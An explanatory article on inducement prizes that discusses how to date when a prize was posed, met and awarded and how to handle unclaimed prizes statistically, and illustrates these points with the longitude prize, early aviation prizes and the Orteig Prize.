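# Inducement prizes and how long their targets took to reach

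## What is an inducement prize, and which dates does it record?

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor offers for a feat nobody has yet performed, with stated conditions for winning. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way of finding a ship's longitude at sea. In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotelier, offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. Other sponsors have offered prizes for human-powered aircraft, private spacecraft, very large prime numbers and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because the sponsor must publicly state what counts as winning, the prize records the date the goal was set and, if anyone succeeds, the date it was reached.

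Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel, reward work that is already finished. The work and the ceremony both have dates, but nobody set the goal beforehand with a reward attached, so there is no day from which to start counting. Recognition prizes can also induce effort. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, gives the example of the Malcolm Baldrige awards, which honour American companies for the quality of their management and carry no cash. Many companies improved their quality programmes in the hope of winning one, but the awards set no goal that one company reaches first.

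### Target prizes and best-entry contests

*Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (National Research Council, 1999), the report of a National Academy of Engineering workshop, divides inducement prizes into two kinds. A best-entry contest rewards the best solution submitted within a given period. A defined-objective contest pays the first entrant to meet a fixed condition and may stay open until someone does. Windham, in an addendum to the report, calls the second kind goal-oriented, but "target prize" is a simpler name.

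Hugh Loebner sponsored both kinds of prize at once. In 1990 he pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose answers nobody could tell from a human's. He also paid $2,000 and a bronze medal every year for the "most human" program entered, however poor the field. The time from announcement to award of a bronze medal therefore depended on the organiser's schedule. The gold medal had no set award date, and the time it stayed unclaimed depended on how hard the task was and how hard people tried.

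Only target prizes give a waiting time, meaning the years from the offer to the winning feat. Two recent prizes show the difference. Both appear in *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) by Challenge Works, a British organisation that has run more than a hundred of them. The Homegrown Innovation Challenge offers C$33 million for systems that grow berries out of season in Canada, and its judges will compare entries at a final deadline in January 2028. The Longitude Prize on AMR (antimicrobial resistance), which opened in 2014, promised its grand prize to the first team with a test that could show in under an hour whether a patient's infection was bacterial or viral. Its organisers did not know whether anyone would ever win, and they kept it open until a team did, in 2024. Those ten years give some indication of how hard the goal was, which the Homegrown prize's fixed deadline cannot.

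Challenge Works reports that judging at a final deadline is now the more common format, so many prizes don't provide a usable waiting time. Economists call this format a tournament, and they call a prize for the first entrant to reach the target a race. A commenter on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* points out that a fixed deadline lets the sponsor describe the goal more vaguely, but the National Research Council says that picking a winner is then likely to take more complex and more subjective judging. *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field*, by Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues, summarises the theory that a sponsor who cares more about quality than speed should do at least as well with a tournament, though a race may keep many entrants from wasting effort.

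Some designs fit neither description well. Blasco and colleagues also tested a tournament with a quality requirement, in which the best entry wins only if it is good enough. If a sponsor runs such a contest every year and an entry first meets the requirement in the fourth, we know only that the feat became possible sometime after the third. Prizes that pay for the spread of a product are even harder to date. In 1992, 24 American utilities pooled $30 million for a refrigerator that used at least 25 percent less energy than regulations required, with part of the money paid for each one sold. Whirlpool won, but the date the goal was met could be that of the prototype, the first sale or the last payment. *Literature review of innovation prizes and their use* cites a 2009 McKinsey report that treated the split between recognition and inducement as too simple and listed six types. One of these,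 the "point solution" prize, rewards answers to a single well-defined problem. It resembles a target prize, but it can still go to the best entry on a set day.

### What a prize record contains

A complete record of a target prize includes the posing date, the condition, the judge, any deadline, the sum, the achievement date and the award date. The CATS ("Cheap Access to Space") Prize, as Windham describes it, illustrates most of these. Two space foundations announced it on November 18, 1998, its posing date. The condition was that a private team launch a two-kilogram payload to at least 200 kilometres without government funding, and the deadline was November 8, 2000. The sum was $250,000, with another $50,000 for the first near miss above 120 kilometres if the main prize was still unclaimed. The achievement and award dates are blank when a prize is announced, and for some prizes they stay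 blank.

The posing date is usually the most certain date in the record. The U.S. Code's section *Prize competitions* requires federal agencies to publish a notice on a public website giving the subject, eligibility rules, registration process, prize amount and basis for choosing a winner. Agencies may not announce a prize until all the money has been appropriated or committed in writing. They may increase the amount later if they publish the increase too, so one posing date can have two amounts. If a sponsor changes the condition partway through, or lets the offer lapse and then renews it, a historian has to decide whether to count from the original date or the new one.

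A prize's condition is only as precise as the judges' ability to check it. A radar track can settle whether a rocket reached 200 kilometres, but whether a program's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's depends on who is asking and for how long. According to the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the European Commission considers whether judges could verify the results against objective standards before it chooses a prize for a topic. American law bars judges from having a financial interest in an entrant or a family tie to one.

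The last two dates are easy to confuse. The achievement date is the day someone did the winning feat, and the award date is the day the sponsor declared the prize won. The feat is checked in between, which may take days for a flight and can take years for a long mathematical proof. Challenge Works awarded the Longitude Prize on AMR after extensive trials of the winning device in doctors' surgeries, so the device had worked for some time before the award.

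A prize may be awarded years after its target is reached, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on January 1, 1950 a shipping company offers £50,000 for the first boat to cross the Atlantic with nobody aboard. On January 1, 1962 a boat drifts into an Irish harbour with its instruments running. The judges argue about whether a radio signal from a passing ship amounted to steering. On January 1, 1965 they decide that it did not, and the company pays. The waiting time is the 12 years from posing to achievement. The 3 years from achievement to award reflect only how long the judges took. A compiler who takes the year of payment from a newspaper will record 15 years and overstate the waiting time by a quarter.

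The start date can also mislead. Pierre de Fermat stated his theorem in the seventeenth century, but the prize for proving it, funded by the German industrialist Paul Wolfskehl, was not offered until 1908. The wait for a proof is far shorter when counted from the prize than from the theorem's statement. Either count is legitimate, depending on whether the question is how long the problem lasted in total or how long it lasted once money was offered.

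### Why unclaimed prizes count

Five more hypothetical target prizes illustrate the most common mistake. An observer lists them at the beginning of 2020.

| Prize | Posed | What happened | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1990 | Met in 1992 | 2 years |
| B | 1995 | Met in 1999 | 4 years |
| C | 1981 | Met in 1990 | 9 years |
| D | 2000 | Deadline passed in 2006, still unmet | more than 6 years |
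| E | 2000 | Still open in 2020 | more than 20 years |

The three prizes that were won took 2, 4 and 9 years, an average of 5. That average leaves out D and E, whose targets turned out to be hard, or at least harder than their sponsors hoped. Counting them as 6 and 20 years raises the average to 8.2, which is still too low because neither target had been met when the observer stopped looking. The true average can't be computed from this table, but it is more than 8.2 years, and it has no upper limit if E is impossible.

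Statisticians call the waiting times of D and E censored because the targets were still unmet when observation stopped, so only a minimum is known for each. Most methods for handling censored times were developed in medicine, where some patients are always still alive when a study closes. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, explain that a censored time always underestimates the true one. *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting patients' survival, warns that discarding censored cases can bias the result. In the table, the middle value of the three winners is 4 years, but the middle value of all five prizes must lie between 6 and 9. A and B come first, and C is third at 9 years unless D's target would have been met sooner, which could not have happened before year 6.

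Clark and colleagues list several ways in which a case becomes censored, and each has a counterpart among prizes. The study may end while the patient is still well, as the observer's list ends in 2020 with E still open. Researchers may lose track of a patient, as happens with an old prize when its sponsor dissolves and nobody keeps the records. Or some other event may end the observation, as the deadline did for D. The usual methods are valid only if the reason for losing a case is unrelated to what would have happened next. A deadline fixed in advance may meet this condition, but a withdrawal does not if the sponsor pulls the money because the goal has come to look hopeless, since the withdrawn prizes are then harder than those that remain. An observer can sometimes avoid the problem by continuing to watch for the feat after the offer ends, as long as the record shows that the money was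 no longer on offer.

The hazard is the chance that somebody will meet a target in the next year, given that nobody has met it yet. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of targets to be met. If 100 targets are open and the hazard is 10 percent a year, ten are met in the first year and nine of the remaining 90 in the second. About 53 are left after six years and about 48 after seven, so the half-life is a little over six and a half years. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, it is about 69 years.

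These figures assume that the hazard never changes. A prize that has stood for fifty years would then be as likely to be won next year as one announced yesterday, which is hard to believe for most real goals. A prize for distance flown gets easier each year that engines improve, so its hazard rises. The hazard of a mixed group of prizes can fall over time even if no single prize gets harder. In a group of 50 easy prizes with a hazard of 20 percent a year and 50 hard ones with a hazard of 1 percent, about 10.5 percent are won in the first year. After ten years, nearly all the easy ones have been won, and the hazard of those left is about 3 percent. A prize in such a group that has gone unclaimed for a long time is probably a hard one.

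### Why forecasters of AGI took an interest

There are no past cases of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person, from which to estimate how long it takes. Forecasters therefore look for a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to help with the estimate. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, compiled a list of prizes for well-specified goals. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looks at when mathematicians posed and settled famous conjectures, because open theoretical problems in AI may be similar. An ambition such as AGI has no agreed start or finish. Tom Davidson, in Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, had to choose a start and used the usual one, a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors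 over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objected that there is no clear-cut first trial, and allowed that people may also disagree over whether a given system is AGI or only some degree of it. A prize appears to start when the sponsor announces it and finish when someone achieves a feat that a judge can check against a condition written in advance.

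## How long did the longitude prize take?

A ship's captain in 1714 could find his latitude from the height of the sun at noon. He had to estimate his longitude, or east-west position, from the ship's speed and heading, and the errors built up on a long voyage. In 1707 a British fleet mistook its course home and struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly. About 2,000 sailors died, according to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022). Parliament offered the longitude prize seven years later.

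A navigator can work out how far east or west of home he is by comparing his local time with the time at his home port. The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour. If a clock set to home time reads two in the afternoon when the sun shows that it is noon where he is, he is 30 degrees west of home. If the clock is an hour wrong, he will misplace his ship by 15 degrees, or 900 nautical miles at the equator.

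John Harrison, a Lincolnshire clockmaker who had by then pursued the reward for some forty years, explained to general readers in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767) that the clock doesn't have to keep perfect time. It may gain or lose time, as long as it does so by the same amount every day, because the navigator can subtract a steady error. Harrison called this daily amount the clock's rate, and he and his judges later quarrelled about it, among other things.

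### What the 1714 Act asked for

The Act offered three sums, depending on accuracy. The extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* gives the limits as one degree of a great circle (60 geographical miles), two thirds of a degree and half a degree. The last two columns below convert each limit into clock error over a voyage of about six weeks to the West Indies.

| Reward | Longitude correct to within | Total clock error allowed | Average per day over 42 days |
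|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 minutes of arc | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | 40 minutes of arc | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| £20,000 | 30 minutes of arc | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds |

The top reward allowed an error of half a degree, which equals two minutes of time. Over 42 days, a clock could gain or lose an average of just under 2.9 seconds a day, after the navigator had allowed for its known rate.

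Besides being accurate, the method had to satisfy the Commissioners, the officials and scholars whom the Act named as judges, that it was "practicable and useful" at sea. Unlike the 30-mile accuracy limit, this condition was a matter of opinion. Half of any reward fell due when the Commissioners agreed that the method protected ships within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half when a ship had sailed to the West Indies within the accuracy limits.

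Parliament believed that methods of finding longitude were already known. The preamble, in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, describes them as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". According to Works in Progress, to "discover" the longitude then meant to disclose a method as well as to find one, and Parliament partly wanted people to reveal their secrets. If so, the Commissioners had some justification in 1765 for demanding to see inside Harrison's watch.

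### Harrison's clocks and the two West Indies trials

For 23 years nobody came close to winning. According to Works in Progress, the Commissioners individually rejected over a hundred poor proposals without holding a formal meeting. The lack of meetings is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* that Parliament never meant to create a standing committee, and Cambridge Digital Library notes that the Astronomer Royal and the Admiralty oversaw sea trials during this period and paid for them from other funds. Still, the first recorded meeting, on July 30, 1737, was about Harrison.

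Harrison came to London in 1730 with his clockwork and asked Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, for advice. Halley told him to look for money elsewhere before approaching the Commissioners, according to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*. Harrison finished his first sea clock, H1, in 1735 and took it to Lisbon and back the next year. The clock went wrong on the trial, according to History Today's *Longitude*, but on the voyage home Harrison identified the landfall correctly when the ship's master was about sixty miles out. The Commissioners gave him £250 to build a better clock, and another £2,000 between 1741 and 1755 for his second and third clocks.

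Harrison's fourth timekeeper, H4, was a watch. In late 1760 he thought it was ready for the full trial. His son William waited five months at Portsmouth for orders, then sailed for Jamaica with the watch in November 1761. On the way out the captain, Digges, bet five to one that the watch was wrong about the ship's position. Digges held his course anyway and sighted Madeira the next morning. Gould (1995) tells this story in *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century*.

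The ship reached Jamaica in January 1762, and the Commissioners appointed three men to compute the result from astronomical observations at Portsmouth and Jamaica. Based on their report, the Commissioners declared that the watch had not kept within the limits. By Harrison's account, they refused to let him name someone to check the computations, then refused to give him a copy. He said that when the House of Commons obtained the computations three years later, two of the three proved nothing and the third was in his favour. Two Commissioners had also objected that the observers at Portsmouth moved an instrument between the morning and afternoon readings.

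The Commissioners agreed to a second voyage late in 1762. This time Harrison wanted the instructions to say that he would be paid without further trouble if the watch succeeded. Lord Sandwich, presiding, told Harrison's son William that the words would be unnecessary. The Navy also took more care over the evidence. Cambridge Digital Library describes a letter asking the Navy's man at Portsmouth to arrange an observatory there and oversee the several locks and keys on the box that held the watch. William sailed in 1764 to Barbados, where Nevil Maskelyne, soon to be Astronomer Royal, had gone to establish the true longitude. The Commissioners certified that the watch had kept its time "considerably within the nearest Limits" of the Act, meaning the half degree that earned £20,000.

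### Why the Commissioners held back half the money

The Commissioners did not pay the £20,000. Viscount Barrington, Treasurer of the Navy and one of the Commissioners, explained why to the House of Commons in 1765, and his notes survive. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers*, he said that the Commissioners did not doubt the trial, but wanted to know how the watch worked and whether anyone could make another before they would call the prize won.

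One good watch proves that a watch can keep the longitude for six weeks, but it is weak evidence that a navy can equip its ships. It was reasonable to worry that the success depended on the skill of Harrison himself, who was 72 in 1765. The Act's word was "Method", and a method that only he could carry out would have been lost when he died.

Parliament changed the terms in May 1765. Harrison would receive half the reward once he had explained the watch and handed over his timekeepers, and the other half once he had made more watches that passed a trial. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* gives the two payments as £7,500 and £10,000. The first was smaller because he had already received £2,500 towards it. That August he took the watch apart before Maskelyne and six examiners, who certified that he had answered every question. He received the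 first payment in October.

Harrison replied that Parliament had changed the rules after he had won. The 1714 Act named a test, and he had passed it. He argued that the Act would not have specified a trial if the Commissioners had always been free to order any trials they liked. He also answered the point about copies. Thomas Mudge, one of the watchmakers among the examiners, had told the Commons that he could make such watches as well as Harrison could, and Harrison expected the price to fall to about £100 each within a few years. In April 1767, after long delays, the Commissioners proposed that his new watches spend ten months with Maskelyne and two on a ship anchored off Kent, but they did not promise to pay him even after those trials.

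Harrison's argument about the voyage is strong, but it gives little weight to the words "practicable and useful". His claims about price and copying were forecasts, though fair ones. The new terms left him very vulnerable because the 1765 Act specified neither the number of watches nor the form of the trial.

Maskelyne tested H4 at Greenwich from May 1766 and concluded that it could not be relied on to keep the longitude within one degree over six weeks, the accuracy required for the £10,000 reward. The watch gained steadily, by 11 minutes and 50 seconds between July 6 and August 17, or 16.9 seconds a day. If ignored, that gain would have put a navigator almost three degrees out after six weeks, but subtracting it would have left only the watch's irregularities. Harrison claimed that these stayed within the Act's limits in any six weeks, excluding the hard frost and positions impossible aboard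 a ship. He accused Maskelyne of judging the first six-week period without correcting for the rate.

If that accusation is accurate, the Greenwich verdict is weak evidence about the watch. But Harrison printed no calculations to support his own claim, and one of the two rates he offered was an average over the whole test, which a navigator could not know before sailing.

Neither side of this quarrel left a fully reliable record. Harrison wrote his pamphlet to get the rest of his money. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779*, the minutes are neither complete nor entirely accurate, and after 1765 they often rely on Maskelyne's notes alone.

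The Commissioners wanted two more watches. Harrison made one and then appealed to King George III, who had it tested. In 1773 Parliament granted Harrison £8,750, which brought his payments since 1737 to £23,065. This was more than the headline reward, though some of it was for building and testing the clocks.

### The rival method, using the Moon

Harrison suspected Maskelyne because Maskelyne favoured a different solution. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so its position can serve as a clock visible from every ship. In the lunar-distance method, the navigator measures the angle between the Moon and the sun or a star, and the height of each above the horizon. He then uses a table to find the time at which an observer at Greenwich would see the same angle, and compares that with his local time.

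The main difficulty in finding longitude by the Moon is precision. The Moon takes nearly two minutes to move one minute of arc, so an error of one minute of arc in the angle misplaces the ship by almost half a degree. The £20,000 limit therefore allowed an error of only about one minute of arc in the tables and the observation combined. Harrison doubted that two good observers on land could usually agree so closely. He also counted six days a month when the Moon is too near the sun to use, and thirteen more when the navigator needs a clear horizon at night and a good watch. He admitted that he might seem to be defending his own invention.

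For decades the obstacle had been the lack of accurate tables of the Moon's motion, which is complicated. Tobias Mayer, a German mathematician, supplied accurate tables in 1755 and 1762, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* records. Maskelyne tried them on a voyage to St Helena and found them dependable. From 1767 the *Nautical Almanac* published tables based on Mayer's every year. Under the 1765 Act Mayer's widow received £3,000, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler, whose work had helped Mayer, received £300.

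Works in Progress defends Maskelyne on the grounds that he knew of a cheaper and better-tested method and wanted more data before trusting a watch that might break. The Commissioners did see the danger of judges with a stake in the result, and Barrington's papers include a note that Commissioners could not win the prize themselves. Mayer's case is also a reason not to credit the prize with everything that followed it, since he was born nine years after the Act and wrote to the Admiralty only after his friends pressed him.

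### Which year counts as the end?

The waits below run from 1714, in calendar years.

| End date | What happened | Wait | Who would defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1762 | H4 reached Jamaica | 48 years | Harrison, who held that the Commissioners had misread the result |
| 1764 | H4 reached Barbados within half a degree | 50 years | Harrison, with the Commissioners' own certificate |
| 1765 | Harrison received half the reward | 51 years | The Commissioners, who thought that he had earned only half |
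| 1767 | The *Nautical Almanac* came into use | 53 years | Maskelyne and other supporters of the lunar method |
| 1773 | Parliament paid Harrison a last grant | 59 years | Anyone who dates a prize by its final payment |
| 1775 | James Cook came home from the Pacific with a copy of H4 | 61 years | Anyone who thinks the Commissioners were right to ask for copies |
| None | Parliament changed the terms in 1774 with the £20,000 unpaid | More than 60 years | A strict reader of the Act |

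Anyone who compiles a list of prizes, as AI Impacts did, has to pick one of these rows. The best choice for an achievement date is 1764, when the watch met the Act's numerical condition and the judges confirmed it in writing. History of Information puts H4 within the limits on both voyages, which would favour 1762, but the Commissioners disputed the 1762 trial at the time. The years 1765 and 1773 are award dates, and the nine years between the Barbados voyage and the last grant reflect the argument over payment.

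The case for 1775 is stronger than Harrison would have allowed. Larcum Kendall, another of the examiners, built the copy that Cook carried, so by then someone other than the inventor had made a watch that worked on a long voyage. Kendall's contract, as Harrison complained, did not hold him responsible for whether the watch worked. If "practicable" means that ordinary shipowners could buy one, the date is later still. Baker and colleagues date the chronometer's development into a stable technology to the five decades after Harrison. Nicholas (2015), in *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, found that patents on chronometers increased after the Board of Longitude, as the Commissioners came to be called, closed in 1828.

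*Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017), a later version of that study, uses a new dataset of chronometer inventors. It argues that the prize drew in key inventors and that payments along the way helped to finance research, while patents, which the Act did not forbid, led inventors to disclose their designs. The 2015 version had reported that the timing of those payments did not systematically affect how many inventors entered or patented. These findings are compatible because money can keep one inventor at work for decades without attracting others. The fifty years are hard to interpret, though, because for 27 of them Harrison lived partly on grants from the body that judged him. Works in Progress argues that the grants mattered more than the £20,000 prize.

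The starting date is also open to challenge. Philip II of Spain offered a reward for finding longitude in 1567. Philip III offered 6,000 ducats and a pension in 1598, and the Dutch States General offered 10,000 florins soon afterwards. Counted from 1598, the wait until the Barbados voyage is 166 years, more than three times the 50 years counted from 1714. The longer figure is the right one for how long governments had offered money for a solution, ignoring the gaps between offers. For the British prize alone, 1714 is the correct start, because that was the prize Harrison and Mayer were pursuing.

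The Spanish and Dutch offers were also prizes. Both governments paid smaller sums for promising work, but nobody won either prize, and both governments eventually gave up. A list that includes the British reward but not the other two would therefore record a success that took fifty years and omit two failures at the same task.

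## How long did prizes for flight and spaceflight take to be won?

Nine prizes for flight and spaceflight offered between 1900 and 1996 took from less than a year to 33 years to be won. The waits varied this much even though most sponsors asked for one flight between named places, or to a stated height, which witnesses could usually confirm on the day. This avoided the kind of argument the Commissioners of Longitude had for years over whether Harrison's watch was "practicable".

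### Airships and early aeroplanes

In April 1900 Henri Deutsch de la Meurthe, a French oil businessman, offered 100,000 francs for the first flight from Saint-Cloud, just outside Paris, around the Eiffel Tower and back within 30 minutes. The round trip was about 11 kilometres, which required an average speed of 22 kilometres an hour. Nobody had yet flown a powered aeroplane, but in 1884 two French officers had steered an electric airship around an 8-kilometre course in 23 minutes, averaging about 21 kilometres an hour, only slightly slower than the prize required.

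Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, tried with small petrol-powered airships. In July 1901 he rounded the tower but took too long and came down in a tree. In August his airship lost gas and hit a hotel. On October 19 he crossed the finishing line about half a minute inside the limit, but his ground crew did not catch his rope until 40 seconds after the limit. The committee argued over which moment counted and gave him the prize on November 4. The prize had taken a year and a half to win.

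The *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, offered £10,000 in November 1906 for a flight from London to Manchester, about 185 miles, within 24 hours and with no more than two stops. Five days earlier, Santos-Dumont had set a European aeroplane distance record of 220 metres. The Wright brothers had flown 24 miles in Ohio in 1905, but few Europeans believed it. The magazine *Punch* mocked the offer by promising the same sum for a flight to Mars. In April 1910 Claude Grahame-White, an English pilot, had to land near Lichfield, more than halfway to Manchester, and the wind wrecked his aircraft on the ground. He tried again a few days later, racing the Frenchman Louis Paulhan, who won the prize by reaching Manchester first on April 28, three years and five months after the offer.

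The Daily Mail's prize for crossing the English Channel was won much faster. In October 1908 the paper offered £500 for a crossing by the end of that year, and when nobody managed one it raised the sum to £1,000 and extended the deadline through 1909. The crossing is about 22 miles, and Wilbur Wright had flown 41 miles near Le Mans in September 1908. An aeroplane could already fly far enough, but the pilot had to do it over water with an engine that might stop. Hubert Latham's engine stopped on July 19, 1909, and he came down in the sea. Louis Blériot crossed six days later, less than ten months after the first offer.

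In April 1913 the *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 for the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic, between North America and Britain or Ireland, within 72 hours. The longest recorded flight was then about 630 miles, around a circuit in France, and the shortest crossing was about three times as long. Rodman Wanamaker, a department store heir, paid for a large Curtiss seaplane to make the attempt. According to Brady's *The Orteig Prize* (2002), the builders finished testing it in the summer of 1914, shortly before war broke out.

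The paper suspended the prize during the war and renewed it in 1918. In May 1919 one crew crashed on takeoff in Newfoundland, and another, Harry Hawker and Kenneth Mackenzie-Grieve, ditched in mid-ocean and survived because a ship was nearby. John Alcock and Arthur Brown landed in Ireland on June 15, after flying about 1,890 miles. They flew a Vickers Vimy, a bomber designed for the war, with Rolls-Royce engines also developed with wartime funding. The prize was won a little over six years after it was first offered, or about two years if the suspension is excluded.

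### The Orteig Prize, 1919 to 1927

Raymond Orteig was a French immigrant in New York who owned two hotels popular with French airmen. On May 22, 1919, about three weeks before Alcock and Brown took off, he wrote to the Aero Club of America to offer $25,000 to the first aviator "of any allied country" to fly nonstop between Paris and New York, in either direction. He left the other details to the club. This Day in Aviation gives the distance as 3,619 miles, nearly twice what Alcock and Brown would cover.

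Orteig set a five-year limit on his prize, and nobody made an attempt in that time. A list of prizes compiled at the end of 1924 would have shown it as expired and unmet, with a waiting time of more than five years.

Orteig renewed the offer in June 1925. He dropped the word "allied", which opened the contest to every nationality, and a board of trustees held the money. Brady quotes the new condition as a crossing "without stop" in a "land or water aircraft (heavier-than-air)". Los Angeles Times' *Lindbergh’s Craft* gives a fuller wording that accepts either Paris or the shores of France. It dates this wording to 1919, though the wording is much closer to the 1925 rules than to Orteig's letter. The renewal date is slightly uncertain because Manawatu Standard's *£5500 Flight* (1925), a New Zealand newspaper item, carried a London report of April 13 that Orteig was offering a prize for a flight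 by a Frenchman from Paris, and that a French designer had already drawn a machine for it.

#### The engine

A plane flying from New York to Paris needed an engine that could lift more than a day's fuel off the ground, then burn it slowly without stopping. The Wright J-5 Whirlwind did this for three crews in the summer of 1927. The Orteig Prize played no part in the engine's development.

After the First World War the US Navy wanted small aircraft that could operate with the fleet. It preferred air-cooled engines to liquid-cooled ones because, according to McCutcheon's *Wright J-5 “Whirlwind”*, the radiator, pipes and coolant added 0.6 to 0.7 pounds per horsepower, and the plumbing caused nearly a fifth of engine failures. For a 220-horsepower engine, the added weight was about 130 to 155 pounds, as much as more than 20 gallons of petrol. A Whirlwind burned 13.2 gallons an hour at cruising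 power, so leaving out the cooling system saved enough weight to carry fuel for more than an hour and a half of extra flying.

No American firm made a satisfactory air-cooled engine of this size, and the large manufacturers did not want to try. In February 1920 the Navy ordered five engines from a tiny company run by Charles Lawrance, which then had only a drafting room in New York. His nine-cylinder J-1 broke down within hours on the test stand and did not pass a 50-hour endurance test until January 1922. According to Langston's *At the Center of the Whirlwind*, a seaplane with a J-1 was the only one of eight to finish a Navy race at Detroit that October, and an order for 200 engines eventually followed. The Navy still doubted that Lawrance could produce them in quantity, so it pushed the Wright company, an aircraft engine maker, into taking over his firm in 1923 by telling Wright it would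 buy no more of its liquid-cooled engines.

Wright improved the design in steps, mostly by changing the cylinders to shed heat better. The first version called the Whirlwind, the J-4, came out in 1924, the year Orteig's first offer ran out. The J-5 had a new cylinder designed by Sam Heron, an engineer who had studied air cooling at the Royal Aircraft Factory in England. He partly filled the hollow stems of the exhaust valves with a salt mixture that carried heat away, and the better cooling and breathing reduced fuel consumption. McCutcheon remarks that five years before the flight to Paris, the United States had no successful air-cooled engine.

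Aircraft could probably have reached Paris without the Whirlwind engine. In October 1926 two French airmen, Dieudonné Costes and Jean Rignot, flew about 3,350 miles from Paris to Persia with a water-cooled engine. That was 93 percent of the distance the Orteig Prize required. The longest flights had been growing steadily, from about 1,890 miles in 1919 to nearly 2,500 miles in 1923, when two US Army pilots crossed America.

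#### The attempts

René Fonck, the leading French ace of the war, made the first attempt. His three-engined Sikorsky S-35 had a divan that turned into a bed and carried a hot dinner for the party to eat in Paris. Its designer, Igor Sikorsky, wanted more tests, but he was short of money and the flying season was ending. The plane had been tested at no more than 20,000 pounds. On September 21, 1926, it set off down the runway at more than 28,000 pounds with four men aboard. It lost a wheel on a rough patch, damaged its tail and burned at the end of the field, and two of the crew died.

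Five more teams were ready, or nearly ready, the next spring.

| Date in 1927 | Crew | Engines | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Richard Byrd and others | Three Whirlwinds | Nosed over while landing from a test flight, injuring Byrd and two others |
| April 24 | Clarence Chamberlin and others | One Whirlwind | Damaged the landing gear, quickly repaired |
| April 26 | Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster | Three Whirlwinds | Crashed on a test with a full load, and both men died |
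| May 8 | Charles Nungesser and François Coli | One Lorraine-Dietrich | Left Paris, passed Ireland and disappeared |
| May 20 | Charles Lindbergh | One Whirlwind | Reached Paris in 33½ hours |

Weight contributed to several of these failures. Davis's plane came out of the factory 1,130 pounds heavier than he wanted. He raised the load a little on each test, and on the last one the plane took off but could not clear a line of trees. Nungesser never tested his plane at full weight, because he thought a heavy takeoff was so dangerous that he wanted to make only one. He dropped his landing gear after takeoff to save 270 pounds and planned to land on the water in New York harbour.

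Lindbergh, an airmail pilot, began thinking about the flight one night in the autumn of 1926. In his 1927 account (Standard Ebooks), he wrote that a modern air-cooled engine, better wing sections and a lighter structure would let a plane reach Paris with a large reserve of fuel. He tried to buy a Bellanca, a single-engined plane already flying with a Whirlwind engine. Its owner, Charles Levine, would sell only if he could choose the crew, so Lindbergh went to Ryan, a small firm in San Diego, which built the *Spirit of St. Louis* in 60 days. According to Model Aviation (1977), his backers put up only $15,000. He flew alone, carried no radio and trimmed the unused parts off his maps. The plane held 450 gallons of fuel, which made up more than half its designed takeoff weight.

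On April 13 Chamberlin and Bert Acosta kept the Bellanca in the air for more than 51 hours, more than long enough to reach Paris. By Brady's account it could have left a week before Lindbergh, but that day was Friday the 13th and Levine was superstitious. Then a navigator Levine had hired went to court over his contract, and an injunction kept the plane grounded until Lindbergh was already over Nova Scotia.

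The Bellanca flew to Germany two weeks later. Byrd reached France at the end of June, found the Paris airfield covered by fog and ditched off the coast. Three aircraft crossed within six weeks, so the target would probably have been reached in 1927 even without Lindbergh. The others might have flown without the money too. Byrd had never entered for the prize, and TIME's *Paris Preliminaries*, published in the weeks before Lindbergh's flight, argued that the purse would hardly pay the interest on what the teams had invested.

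#### Did Lindbergh qualify?

Lindbergh's flight met the prize's condition, but he had not given the sixty days' notice that the rules required. Anselmo's *90 Years Ago In Aviation Week* records that he asked about the terms in January 1927, and Model Aviation reports that the National Aeronautic Association accepted his entry in late March. Sixty days from then ran to the last week of May, but he left on May 20. Had he waited, he would have risked losing to the Bellanca, whose backers had also missed the deadline. At Orteig's request, the trustees waived the notice requirement and paid Lindbergh on June 16.

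Lindbergh received his money in under four weeks despite breaking a rule, whereas Harrison waited nine years for his last grant although he had passed the test in the Act. This was partly because Orteig wanted to see the flight made, and nobody doubted that it had been, while the Commissioners wanted a method that the whole Navy could use.

The target was reached on May 21, 1927, one day short of eight years after the letter and two years after the renewal. Eight years is the better measure of how long the target stood because the route and the sum never changed, although no prize was on offer for about a year between the two terms.

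### Aircraft powered by people

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a flight by a human-powered aircraft in a figure of eight around two points half a mile apart. AeroVironment's *33rd Anniversary of the First Human Powered Flight* (2010) says the aircraft had to clear a ten-foot hurdle at the start and again at the end. VICE's *Today Yesterday* says it had to stay at least ten feet up all the way round, which would have been much harder. AeroVironment was the winner's own company, so its account is more likely to be right.

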